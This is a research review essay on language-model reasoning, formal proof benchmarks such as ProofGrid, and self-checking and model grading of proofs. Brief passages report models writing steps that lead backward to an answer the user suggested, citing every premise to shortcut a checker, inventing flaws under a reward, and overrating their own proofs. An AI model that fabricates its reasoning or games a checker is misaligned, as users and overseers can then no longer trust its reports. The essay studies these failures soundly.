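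This fits Zhang's third claim, because the model had learned to add and to explain addition separately. But this time the model calculated correctly and explained its calculation incorrectly, the reverse of the 9.11 and 9.9 case. A fluent explanation given after an answer is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached the answer.

The same study is harder to reconcile with Zhang's claim that mixed meanings prevent stable arithmetic. The component that handled 6 + 9 was also active in texts as different as tables of astronomical measurements and journal citations. In the citations, the model had to predict the year of a volume by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

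### How trained models carry out deductions

To write a proof, a model must choose which facts and rules to use, as well as calculate. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) applied activation patching to multi-step written deductions. They gave five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, lists of facts and if-then rules that used letters in place of words. The models were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another fact, and choosing a rule.

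Each of these decisions depended mostly on about 3% of the network's *attention heads*, the separate units that make up attention. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a model on an altered problem but restored the original activity of only those heads, the model's original preference for a fact or rule returned almost completely. For the decision to stop adding facts, about 60% to 85% of the original preference returned.

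They then switched off the most important heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total. The models kept writing in the format of a deduction, but almost none of the steps were correct. Switching off the same number of random heads did far less damage. Producing text that looks like a proof therefore doesn't require all the heads that choose valid steps. This is stronger evidence for a split than Zhang's maps, because the researchers changed the network and observed the effect.

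The heads also mattered across several writing formats and on two established deduction tests, so the models had at least some mechanisms they could reuse. These were far from reliable, since even with all heads active, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right on the researchers' own problems and Llama 3.1 8B got about 50%. Nguyen and colleagues note that switching off heads can also disrupt a network in unrelated ways, and it did lower the models' general knowledge scores.

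It is unclear how far these findings apply to the leading models. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

### Is the chain of thought a crutch or part of the reasoner?

Zhang accepts that written steps extend what a transformer can compute, but he calls them "compensatory rather than curative". Each step still relies on stored patterns, he argues, and the model has to judge when and how to break a problem into steps. He tested this with multiplication problems, forbidding the models to use tools. They first answered directly, and then followed a correct step-by-step method that he supplied. There were about 20 problems of each length in the second test:

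| Model | Five digits, direct | Five digits, with steps | Ten digits, direct or with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 100% | 0% |

Zhang emphasizes the ten-digit problems, where Gemini and Claude got at least 95% of the individual steps right but failed every problem when they added up the results. But adding many long numbers is itself a long procedure, and he had told the models not to correct themselves. The five-digit results count against his third claim. Claude and Gemini went from failing most or all of the problems to solving nearly all of them, so written instructions can guide execution.

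The opposing view is that the chain of thought is part of how a transformer computes. Even a short answer can take several forward passes, and the written steps serve as working memory between them. If so, the limits of one pass are weak evidence of what the model can do over many passes, just as the limits of a single processor operation are weak evidence of what a whole program can do.

This view supports saying that a model works unaided when it relies on a chain of thought. Zhang's objection that transformers compute inefficiently doesn't change that. He estimates that a transformer needs about a trillion elementary operations to multiply two ten-digit numbers, while an ordinary processor needs about a hundred. This inefficiency is a good reason to use a calculator, but it doesn't show that the model can't multiply.

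His argument is stronger when a model answers immediately, because the model may then answer without using the procedure it could have explained. Written steps count as reasoning only if they contribute to the answer. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that wrote a row of dots in place of steps did no better than models that answered directly, so the content of the steps matters. But the steps don't always contribute. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine of 23,423, it worked backward from an answer the user had suggested and wrote steps leading to it. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, however, it did use the square root of 64.

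### Do inexact passes make long calculations unreliable?

Zhang argues that reliable execution is impossible partly because a single pass only approximates the right calculation. But each pass ends with the model choosing one token. If the correct token is still the most likely and the model chooses it, the small internal errors disappear, and the next step starts from an exact symbol.

Adding two numbers column by column involves only 200 cases, because each column has one of ten digits from each number and a carry of 0 or 1. A network that had only memorized these cases could add numbers of any length exactly, as long as it always found the right column and carry. Memorized patterns can therefore be enough to perform an exact algorithm if the model writes down the intermediate results.

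Keeping track of the calculation was the harder part in the running-sum and MD5 experiments, too. Models often choose tokens with some randomness, so even an unlikely mistake will eventually occur in a long enough text. But GPT-5's result on the running-sum task shows that errors can be rare enough for long calculations to succeed, even though no proof guarantees that each pass is exact.

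## What happens when models must write every proof step formally

At any point in a proof, many steps are valid but only some lead toward the conclusion, whereas in a long sum the next operation is always clear. Prose also lets a writer skip a justification, so readers can't always tell a harmless omission from a mistake. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a set of tests in which models write proofs in a small formal language and a program checks each step, so models can't skip a justification. The prompt describes the whole language. Other benchmarks have models translate prose proofs into Lean, which requires a good knowledge of Lean and its library.

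The 15 tasks fall into a few types. In proof writing, the model has to derive a given conclusion from given premises. In proof checking, it has to find the first error in a proof or report that there is none. In masking and gap-filling tasks, it has to reconstruct missing parts of a proof. Most problems use propositional logic, in which letters stand for statements that are either true or false, so knowledge of a subject helps little. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

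### A proof language that fits in a prompt

The main language is NDL, short for natural-deduction language. One easy problem gives the premises "B if and only if A" and "B", and the model has to derive "A and B". This NDL proof solves it:

```
assert premise-1 := (B <==> A)
assert premise-2 := B
# Derive: (A & B)
{
  B-implies-A := left-iff on premise-1;
  A BY mp on B-implies-A, premise-2;
  (A & B) BY both on A, B
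}
```

The rule `left-iff` extracts the first half of an "if and only if" statement, here "if B then A". The rule `mp`, for *modus ponens*, combines that with B to give A, and `both` joins A and B. The formula before `BY` is the result the writer expects, and the checker compares it with what the rule produces. The checker also tracks which formulas hold at each point and rejects a step that relies on any other formula. The command `assume` opens a block in which a temporary hypothesis holds. NDL has 24 rules of inference.

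On this problem, GPT-5.2 mistakenly used `right-iff`, which gives "if A then B", and named the result `B-implies-A`. The name suggests that the model had the correct target formula but chose the wrong rule, even though the prompt defined that rule and gave examples.

### Two checkers

A strict checker rejects GPT-5.2's proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also wrote a more lenient checker that repairs small slips and continues. It adds missing semicolons and brackets, treats "not not A" as A, ignores the order of the parts in "A and B", and accepts a left-hand rule where the proof needs the right-hand one. It stops at the first substantive error, such as a step that relies on a formula the proof has not established. This lets the researchers see how many proofs fail only because of small slips, and what kind of error stops the rest.

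Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a clear and correct plan in English for one long problem. Its formal proof failed almost immediately because the model grouped "P and Q and R" as "(P and Q) and R", while NDL groups it as "P and (Q and R)".

Repairs raised a model's score by 19 percentage points on average on the easiest writing task, which has 400 problems with mostly two or three letters each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, went from 93% to 99%, and the worst, GPT-4o, from 10% to 15%. The models in between gained the most. For example, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 21% to 60%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain that repairs can't help a model that rarely finds a proof, and that the best models make few slips to repair.

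### Diagnosing a faulty circuit

The gap is widest on PL2-PW, a harder task with 200 problems. Each problem describes an electronic circuit that has given the wrong output, and the model must prove that at least one component is faulty.

Suppose a circuit has two gates. If gate 1 works, its output is the opposite of input B. If gate 2 works, its output is true exactly when input A and gate 1's output are both true. A is true, B is false, and gate 2's output is false. If both gates worked, gate 1's output would be true because B is false, and gate 2's output would then be true because A is also true. Gate 2's output is false, so at least one gate is broken. The ProofGrid problems follow this pattern with about ten premises and 18 letters, and the researchers rewrote many premises in equivalent but less obvious forms.

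| Model | With repairs | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 3% |
| o3 | 39% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the leading models usually find a sound strategy but carry it out badly. They argue that the repairs add no ideas, so if a proof passes once a program has fixed its brackets and swapped a left-hand rule for a right-hand one, it must already have contained the chain of reasoning. The weak models' scores support this. DeepSeek-V3.1 made about 33 repairable errors per proof, but fixing them raised its score only from 0% to 5%, because its proofs usually contained no valid argument.

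Claude Opus 4.5 shows the opposite weakness. Its rate of repairable slips per line was the lowest of any model, at 3.9%, but it proved only 14% of the problems. Careful execution and good planning are therefore partly separate abilities.

The slips seem to be concentrated in certain proofs, perhaps because a model that misunderstands a rule misapplies it repeatedly. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 5.7 slips per 100 lines. One correct proof on this task has 62 lines, and if every line had the same independent risk, a proof of that length would be free of slips only about 3% of the time. Yet nearly half of the Gemini proofs that passed when repairs were allowed needed none.

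The strategies are not always sound either. On one easy problem, the hard part was deriving A. GPT-5 planned to derive it from "not C or A" by considering each case, but had no way to get from "not C" to A. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe the repaired score as the answer to a weaker question, whether a model can usually find a "roughly correct" plan.

### Harder problems in a simpler language

Another task, PL3-PW, removes most opportunities for slips. Its language has no named rules. The model writes a conclusion, the word `from`, and up to five formulas that already hold, and a SAT solver checks whether the conclusion follows from them. The limit of five prevents a model from citing every premise at once and jumping to the final conclusion, as OpenAI's models tried to do before the researchers added the limit.

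The gap between the checkers nearly closed because the models had so little notation to get wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72% with repairs and 67% without, GPT-5.2 scored 53% and 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 44% and 41%. Most of the leading models' remaining failures were logical errors.

The 300 problems come from eight families that logicians use to test automatic provers, and scores varied greatly between families. The best models solved nearly all the problems made of long chains of implications. On one such problem, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 all found the same eight-step proof, half as long as the one from Vampire, a leading automatic prover.

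Gemini 3.1 Pro also did the harder job of working out what some of the formulas represented. Seventy of the problems are disguised versions of graph coloring, in which every point of a network gets one of three colors and connected points must differ. The model is given only formulas about letters such as A13 and A14, with no mention of points or colors. In over a dozen cases, Gemini's output identified each group of three letters as the possible colors of one point. For one problem, it identified four points that were all connected to each other, recognized that three colors were not enough, and built its proof on that. A model that only matched patterns in individual formulas would be unlikely to reconstruct the network.

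Arkoudas and Batzoglou concede that this weakens ProofGrid as a test of reasoning without prior knowledge, since Gemini must have learned about graph coloring elsewhere. But it still had to work out that the knowledge applied.

Problems that depend on counting or parity were much harder. If each side of a triangle is marked true or false, and a corner counts as true when exactly one of its two sides is true, then the number of true corners is always even, because each side affects two corners. A person who notices this can immediately prove that exactly one true corner is impossible, and the same argument works for any network. The model receives only a separate formula for each corner, none of which is contradictory by itself.

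In the counting problems, some formulas require at least half of certain connections and others allow at most half, and rounding makes the two totals incompatible. Every model solved fewer than 40% of these. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models can recover a hidden structure made of relationships but struggle when the contradiction appears only in a total. Resolution, an older technique that is standard in automatic provers, needs extremely long proofs for large problems of both kinds. But the ProofGrid versions are small, and a standard prover can solve nearly all of them in under 300 steps.

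### Errors that models recognize when asked

Many of the logical errors were elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 had established "A16 or A15" and then inferred A15, which doesn't follow because A16 could be true and A15 false. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 about this inference separately, it rejected it every time and gave that counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", a fallacy that introductory logic courses warn against. It also rejected the step when asked. Gemini may have confused two premises with similar numbers here, but some of its other errors have no such explanation.

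Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this *epistemic instability*, meaning that a model's answers in one setting contradict its answers in another. To measure it, they tested nine leading models. They took one faulty step from every proof that contained a logical error and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models recognized all 928 steps as errors and supplied suitable counterexamples, so they weren't just answering "no" to everything. Each model's average difficulty rating for its own errors was between 1.15 and 1.74, on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

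The researchers turned these results into an Epistemic Stability Index. If r is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model rejects when asked separately, then

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)

The constant γ controls how heavily the index penalizes small amounts of inconsistency, and the researchers set it to 5. A model that never contradicts itself scores 1, and a model that does so in every proof scores 0. These are the results for the 300 problems of PL3-PW:

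| Model | Proofs with a self-rejected step | Share | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

The index makes the problem look larger than it is because it uses a logarithm. Arkoudas and Batzoglou interpret GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance that one of its proofs contradicts the model's own judgment, but only 19% of its proofs did. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs.

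Because every model recognized every error, the index here also measures only how many proofs contained a logical error. A model can improve its score by giving the researchers less to analyze. o3 sometimes returned an empty proof, and most of Grok 4's failed proofs failed on syntax first, so both models may look more stable than they are.

### Why would a model accept a step it knows is wrong?

Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the instability to a lack of *modularity*. In an ordinary program, a function works only with its own inputs, and the rest of the program can't disturb it. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from anywhere in the text. The researchers suggest that irrelevant parts of a long proof therefore interfere with the judgment of each step. If so, a model that reliably solves small problems could still fail at a task made up entirely of them.

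Part of the effect would appear without any interference. If a model's errors were purely random, it would mostly answer correctly when asked again about the steps it got wrong, because a random error seldom happens twice in the same place. But random error doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers estimate that the nine models made logical errors on about 1% to 4% of their proof lines. At those rates, 928 repeat questions should have produced about 26 wrong answers, but there were none. The models seem to judge a step more reliably on its own than inside a proof.

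Interference is only one possible reason for the inconsistency. Another is that a model can devote its whole chain of thought to one step when asked about it separately, but must divide that effort among dozens of steps when writing a proof. Self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes, could also contribute. The researchers compared the models' answers but did not trace what happened inside the networks, so the evidence for the inconsistency is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

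### Checking someone else's proof

The models were much better at checking proofs than at writing them. One checking task used 300 proofs from an automatic prover, mostly for the PL3-PW problems. The researchers had introduced errors into 53 of the proofs, and a model got credit for a faulty proof only if it identified the faulty step.

| Model | Writing proofs | Checking all 300 | Checking the 53 faulty ones |
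|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 96% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 87% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 84% | 64% |
| o3 | 22% | 83% | 52% |

The overall checking scores make the models look better than they are, because a program that called every proof correct would score 82%. The last column is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged all 53 faulty proofs, though it didn't always locate the step with the error. GPT-5.2 had more trouble with correct proofs and rejected 12% of them.

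Checking is easier, probably because the checker can take one step at a time, while the writer has to search for a route to the conclusion. Proof length made little difference for the better models in this task, except in one family with very long formulas. But even the strongest models struggled in a separate test with more deeply nested proofs of several hundred lines.

Weaker models often reported errors that didn't exist. On a task with 150 correct and 150 incorrect NDL proofs, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300. GPT-4.1 reported an error in one correct proof, but its description of the error contradicted itself and ended by concluding that the proof was correct.

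The models' stated confidence was mostly a poor guide to whether they were right. In a task on equations, they filled a gap in a proof and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings into probabilities. Only GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came reasonably close, with confidence and accuracy differing by an average of 12 or 13 percentage points, compared with more than 20 for every other model.

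### New notation, a single attempt and older models

Arkoudas and Batzoglou infer from models' scores on the strict checker that models need external scaffolding to turn their plans into valid formal proofs. But a model could score badly for reasons that have little to do with rigor.

One objection is that the models had hardly ever seen NDL before. The researchers acknowledge that even a brilliant logician would make mistakes on a first attempt at a new language. They reply that NDL takes only a few pages to describe, that the prompt includes examples, and that many programming languages use the same semicolons and curly braces. They chose an unfamiliar language deliberately, because success in a familiar one such as Lean might come partly from memory.

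This is a good reason to use NDL for comparing models, but it makes the strict scores hard to interpret. Several of the errors look like habits from other languages. Models nested entire proofs inside a rule, which many programming languages would allow but NDL doesn't, and o3-mini wrote C-style comments. No ProofGrid task poses the same problems in a language the models know well, so these results don't show how much of the gap would disappear with practice.

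One of the gap-filling tasks has 50 long proofs, typically about 400 lines with 45 gaps, so the prompt contains hundreds of lines of correct NDL. On this task, the two checkers gave almost the same scores: 25% and 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35% and 31% for GPT-5.2, and 51% on both for GPT-5.4, a newer model. Perhaps the models made fewer mistakes because they had more examples to copy, but most of the missing pieces were also very short, which left less room for error.

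The choice of formal system also matters. With repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and GPT-5.2 scored 98% on the first writing task. On another task, the models had to use a Hilbert system, which has three basic axioms and one rule. The problems were shorter and easier on average, but with a more limited set of repairs, the models scored 71% and 39%. People also find Hilbert proofs awkward, since even "if A then A" takes several steps. A low score in one formal system is therefore weak evidence about how well a model reasons in general.

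The models also had only one attempt and received no error messages, whereas a person who writes Lean code sees an error, fixes it and tries again. A single error message would probably resolve many of the slips in ProofGrid, such as a missing bracket or the wrong half of an "if and only if". The researchers left out this feedback to measure what models can do alone. The strict scores are appropriate for that purpose, and they show that most of these models could not reliably produce a valid formal proof unaided. They don't measure how much help the models would need, and a checker that reports the first error gives much less help than a solver that finds the proof.

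The strict scores were rising fast. On circuit diagnosis, successive Gemini models scored 3%, 5% and 44%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou recall that when they began in late 2024, they feared even their easiest tasks would be too hard, but within a year the best models could solve them easily. They now consider the debate over whether such systems can reason at all to be settled: "they can". The paper has GPT-5.4 results only for the gap-filling task above and none for the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 50-point gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro may no longer be typical.

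### Familiar mathematics with the names removed

Another experiment used a familiar language and changed only the names. The Natural Number Game is a tutorial in which players build up arithmetic from a few axioms, proving facts about operations such as addition and multiplication. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) calls it a rite of passage for Lean beginners. Models have probably seen many solutions to it, so they might produce a correct proof from memory.

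Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, created an Obfuscated Natural Number Game to test this. A program replaced characters in names such as `add` and `succ` (for "successor", the next number) with random ones but kept the logical structure the same. There were five levels, ranging from slightly altered names to complete nonsense. For each of 68 theorems, the prompt gave the renamed definitions, the theorems proved so far and a list of permitted tactics, and Lean checked the answer. Five models tried every theorem five times at each level.

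All five models took longer to answer when the names were scrambled. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general-purpose models, also solved significantly fewer problems. The three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, showed no significant drop. Li concludes that the general-purpose models relied partly on the meanings of names, while the reasoning models could work from the logical structure.

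The second half of that conclusion is less certain. With only five runs per level, the test could have missed a small drop, and GPT-5's result was not far from the usual significance threshold (p = 0.086, against 0.05). The renamed system is still ordinary arithmetic, and a model could recognize it from the structure of the axioms. Li found no model that mentioned recognizing it, but a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. A system of axioms that nobody had studied would be a stronger test.

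Random names did little measurable harm to GPT-5 when it was writing Lean. In ProofGrid, it had to learn NDL's grammar and the exact behavior of each rule from the prompt. On the easiest problems, a third of its proofs that passed with repairs failed the strict check. Unfamiliar rules may therefore be a greater obstacle for reasoning models than unfamiliar names, but the two experiments used different problems, so they can't establish this by themselves.

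## Whether models can check their own informal proofs

When Arkoudas and Batzoglou showed models single faulty steps from the models' own formal proofs, the models recognized every error. Checking an informal proof is harder because the prose leaves out steps and nobody points to the suspicious step. It is also harder to measure how well models check informal proofs, since no program can determine whether their judgments are correct. The first researchers to study self-checking therefore used questions with known answers, and later researchers paid mathematicians to grade proofs.

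### Early experiments with self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 became less accurate on grade-school math problems after reviewing their own answers, although many researchers at the time expected review to help. Each model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and then answered again with its review in view, with a separate prompt for each step. On 200 problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Llama 2 fell from 62% to 36.5%.

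Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the answer key to stop the review once an answer was right. This kept the model from replacing correct answers with wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the math problems, and its changes turned right answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones. GPT-4 had even less room to gain. It started with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so wrongly changing even a small share of the right answers could outweigh all its corrections.

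Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles that a short program can check exactly: the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph coloring, Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks), and "Mystery" Blocksworld, the same task with the names disguised. In the first version of the test, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it found an error, for up to 15 rounds. In the second, a program judged the solution and reported the first error. In the third, GPT-4 received the original prompt up to 15 times, without feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

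| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program judges, with feedback | Program judges, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

In a separate count of its verdicts on graph colorings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. Its criticisms often cited connections that weren't in the graph. It then produced worse solutions until time ran out. In Blocksworld, it wrongly rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-checking helped. So whether self-checking helped depended on how often the checker was wrong.

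Stechly and colleagues, including Kambhampati, took these results as support for leaving the checking to a sound external verifier. That was reasonable given GPT-4's results, but neither team had trained a model to check, and both worked before reasoning models appeared.

### Five thousand proofs graded by hand

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of informal proofs by reasoning models. Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 5,062 proofs for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, who had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect and accepted 43%.

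Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, and p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error.

In the corpus, models gave correct answers more often than valid proofs. On problems with a final answer, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right answer about equally often. When Dekoninck and colleagues also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy dropped by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

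Next, the researchers asked models to judge 292 of the proofs. Only 36% of these were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 61.4%. GPT-5 scored 89.3%, close to the rate at which two human judges agreed. The human labels also contain errors, so GPT-5's true accuracy was probably nearer 94%, if its errors were independent of the human judges' errors. Giving GPT-5 the official solution barely changed its score (89.0%). A small open model improved from 70.7% to 83.8% after training on the human verdicts.

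Three of the four models compared were least accurate when judging their own proofs. o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, against 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. Its proofs weren't unusually hard to judge, since Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 92% of them correctly. Gemini judged only 79% of its own proofs correctly.

Even an imperfect judge can help to choose among several attempts. In one experiment, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of difficult problems. A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini marked or scored each proof separately and submitted one of those it rated highest, the figure rose to 36%. When it compared the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, the figure reached 47%. It may be easier to see which of two proofs is better than to decide whether either is correct. But a tournament produces a winner even when all eight proofs are wrong, so winning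 does not prove that a proof is valid.

### Training a model to grade prose

Shao and colleagues built DeepSeekMath-V2 around a trained grader. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. In training, the grader listed a proof's faults and gave it a score. The grader's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, so it earned 0.5 for giving 0.5 to a proof the expert had scored 0.

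Under this reward, the grader could earn credit for giving a flawed proof the right low score even if it invented the flaw. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to decide whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the result. The average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those quality figures, and training had rewarded the first grader for high ratings from it.

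The grader's scores then served as the reward for training a proof writer. Here the weakness seen in the Open Proof Corpus turned up again. When the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore split the reward:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

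The self-assessment scores well only if it agrees with the grader and satisfies the meta-verifier. A model earns 0 for a worthless proof that it rates as flawless, but 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and correctly explains why. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults received the lowest score any run had given it, and a proof with none counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure entirely replaced human graders. Its scores agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks, but if every run missed a mistake, the flawed proof would have entered the training data labelled correct.

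For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It picked the highest-scoring proofs, revised them to address the criticisms, and graded the new versions. The search stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts who marked the best proofs credited the model with five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and with 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates where the top human score was 90. When the model had not fully solved a problem, it had usually identified the real gaps in its proof.

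These results overturn the broad conclusion people drew from the early experiments. A model can improve its own proofs by criticizing them, provided its developers train it to criticize and it uses a lot of computation to check them.

### What repeated checks can remove

A numerical example shows why passing many checks looks convincing. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 60 are right, and a check passes 95% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. It passes 57 right proofs and 4 wrong ones, so 93% of the accepted proofs are right. If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it passes about 54 of the 57 right proofs and an average of 0.4 of the 4 wrong ones, which raises the share of accepted proofs that are right to 99%.

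The gain depends on the checks making independent errors. Suppose instead that 2 of the 40 wrong proofs contain a mistake the model never detects, such as a false lemma that looks standard. Those two pass every check, and the other 38 pass a little over 5% of the time, so the overall pass rate for wrong proofs is still 10%.

| Checks | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are right |
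|---|---|---|---|
| One | 57 | 4 | 93% |
| Two, with independent errors | 54 | 0.4 | 99% |
| Two, with two mistakes that neither detects | 54 | 2.1 | 96% |
| Two, with identical errors | 57 | 4 | 93% |

Further checks can't bring the number of wrong proofs accepted below two, and each one may reject some correct proofs. If the false alarms are independent, only 26 of the 60 correct proofs pass all 16 checks, and the share of accepted proofs that are correct falls back to 93%.

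Even with a single check, an accepted proof is less likely to be right on harder problems, because fewer of the proofs being checked are right. If only 10 of the 100 proofs are right, the same check accepts about as many wrong proofs as right ones. A checker that works well on contest problems could therefore be much less trustworthy on open problems, where most attempts fail.

The Open Proof Corpus provides some evidence of how often a model repeats its errors when it checks the same proof again. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each proof five times and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy only from 89.3% to 90.8%. If the errors had been independent, the majority would almost never have been wrong, and measured accuracy would have been about 95%, the highest possible given the mistakes in the human labels. The estimate is rough because it is based on 292 proofs, but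 it suggests that GPT-5 mostly repeated its mistakes.

### Model graders in 2026

Assigning partial credit is harder than judging whether a proof is right or wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error was meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. Twenty models then graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalizes large differences most. Two human experts reached 0.76, higher than any model.

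The experts gave identical scores only 58% of the time, though they were within a point of each other 85% of the time. So this result is compatible with GPT-5's near-human score on the Open Proof Corpus. A model may be about as good as a person at rejecting proofs that other models wrote, and still be worse at deciding how many points to deduct for an error that someone has hidden on purpose. Ospanov and colleagues got the same models to grade better by having them argue for every possible score and then judge which argument was fairest.

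Model graders can also be too generous. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for hard Olympiad-style problems. The average over 64 grading attempts was 73.8%, 11.9 points above the human rating. Averaging more grades doesn't remove a bias they share. A stricter rule for combining the grades gave 57.7%, slightly below the human rating.

The most informative test of a natural-language verifier took place at the 2026 IMO, where official graders marked the submitted proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that follows the DeepSeekMath-V2 design and uses no formal prover or other tools. Three versions of one model wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round. Two of the versions graded each proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were perfect. Otherwise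 it revised the best proofs and tried again, for up to eight rounds. All three versions then scored the final candidates to choose which proof to submit.

Unlike in the earlier design, the researchers did not reward the proof writer for honest self-assessment during reinforcement learning, and relied on separate grading instead. They also found that adding a second version of the model let them solve problems that the first could not, whereas doubling the number of attempts by one version helped little.

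The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold medal cutoff. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own graders and a separate panel of models that scored the proofs after the contest both estimated about 32 points. Both overestimates came from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute them to a "shared blind spot" in model-based grading.

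That error is too small for the panel to have unanimously accepted the submission for either Problem 3 or Problem 6, because a proof with 16 perfect verdicts would have added a full 7 points to the internal estimate. The panel only gave those submissions too much partial credit. The four proofs worth full marks account for the rest of the estimate. On this occasion the strict rule separated complete proofs from incomplete ones, although six problems are far too few to establish an error rate.

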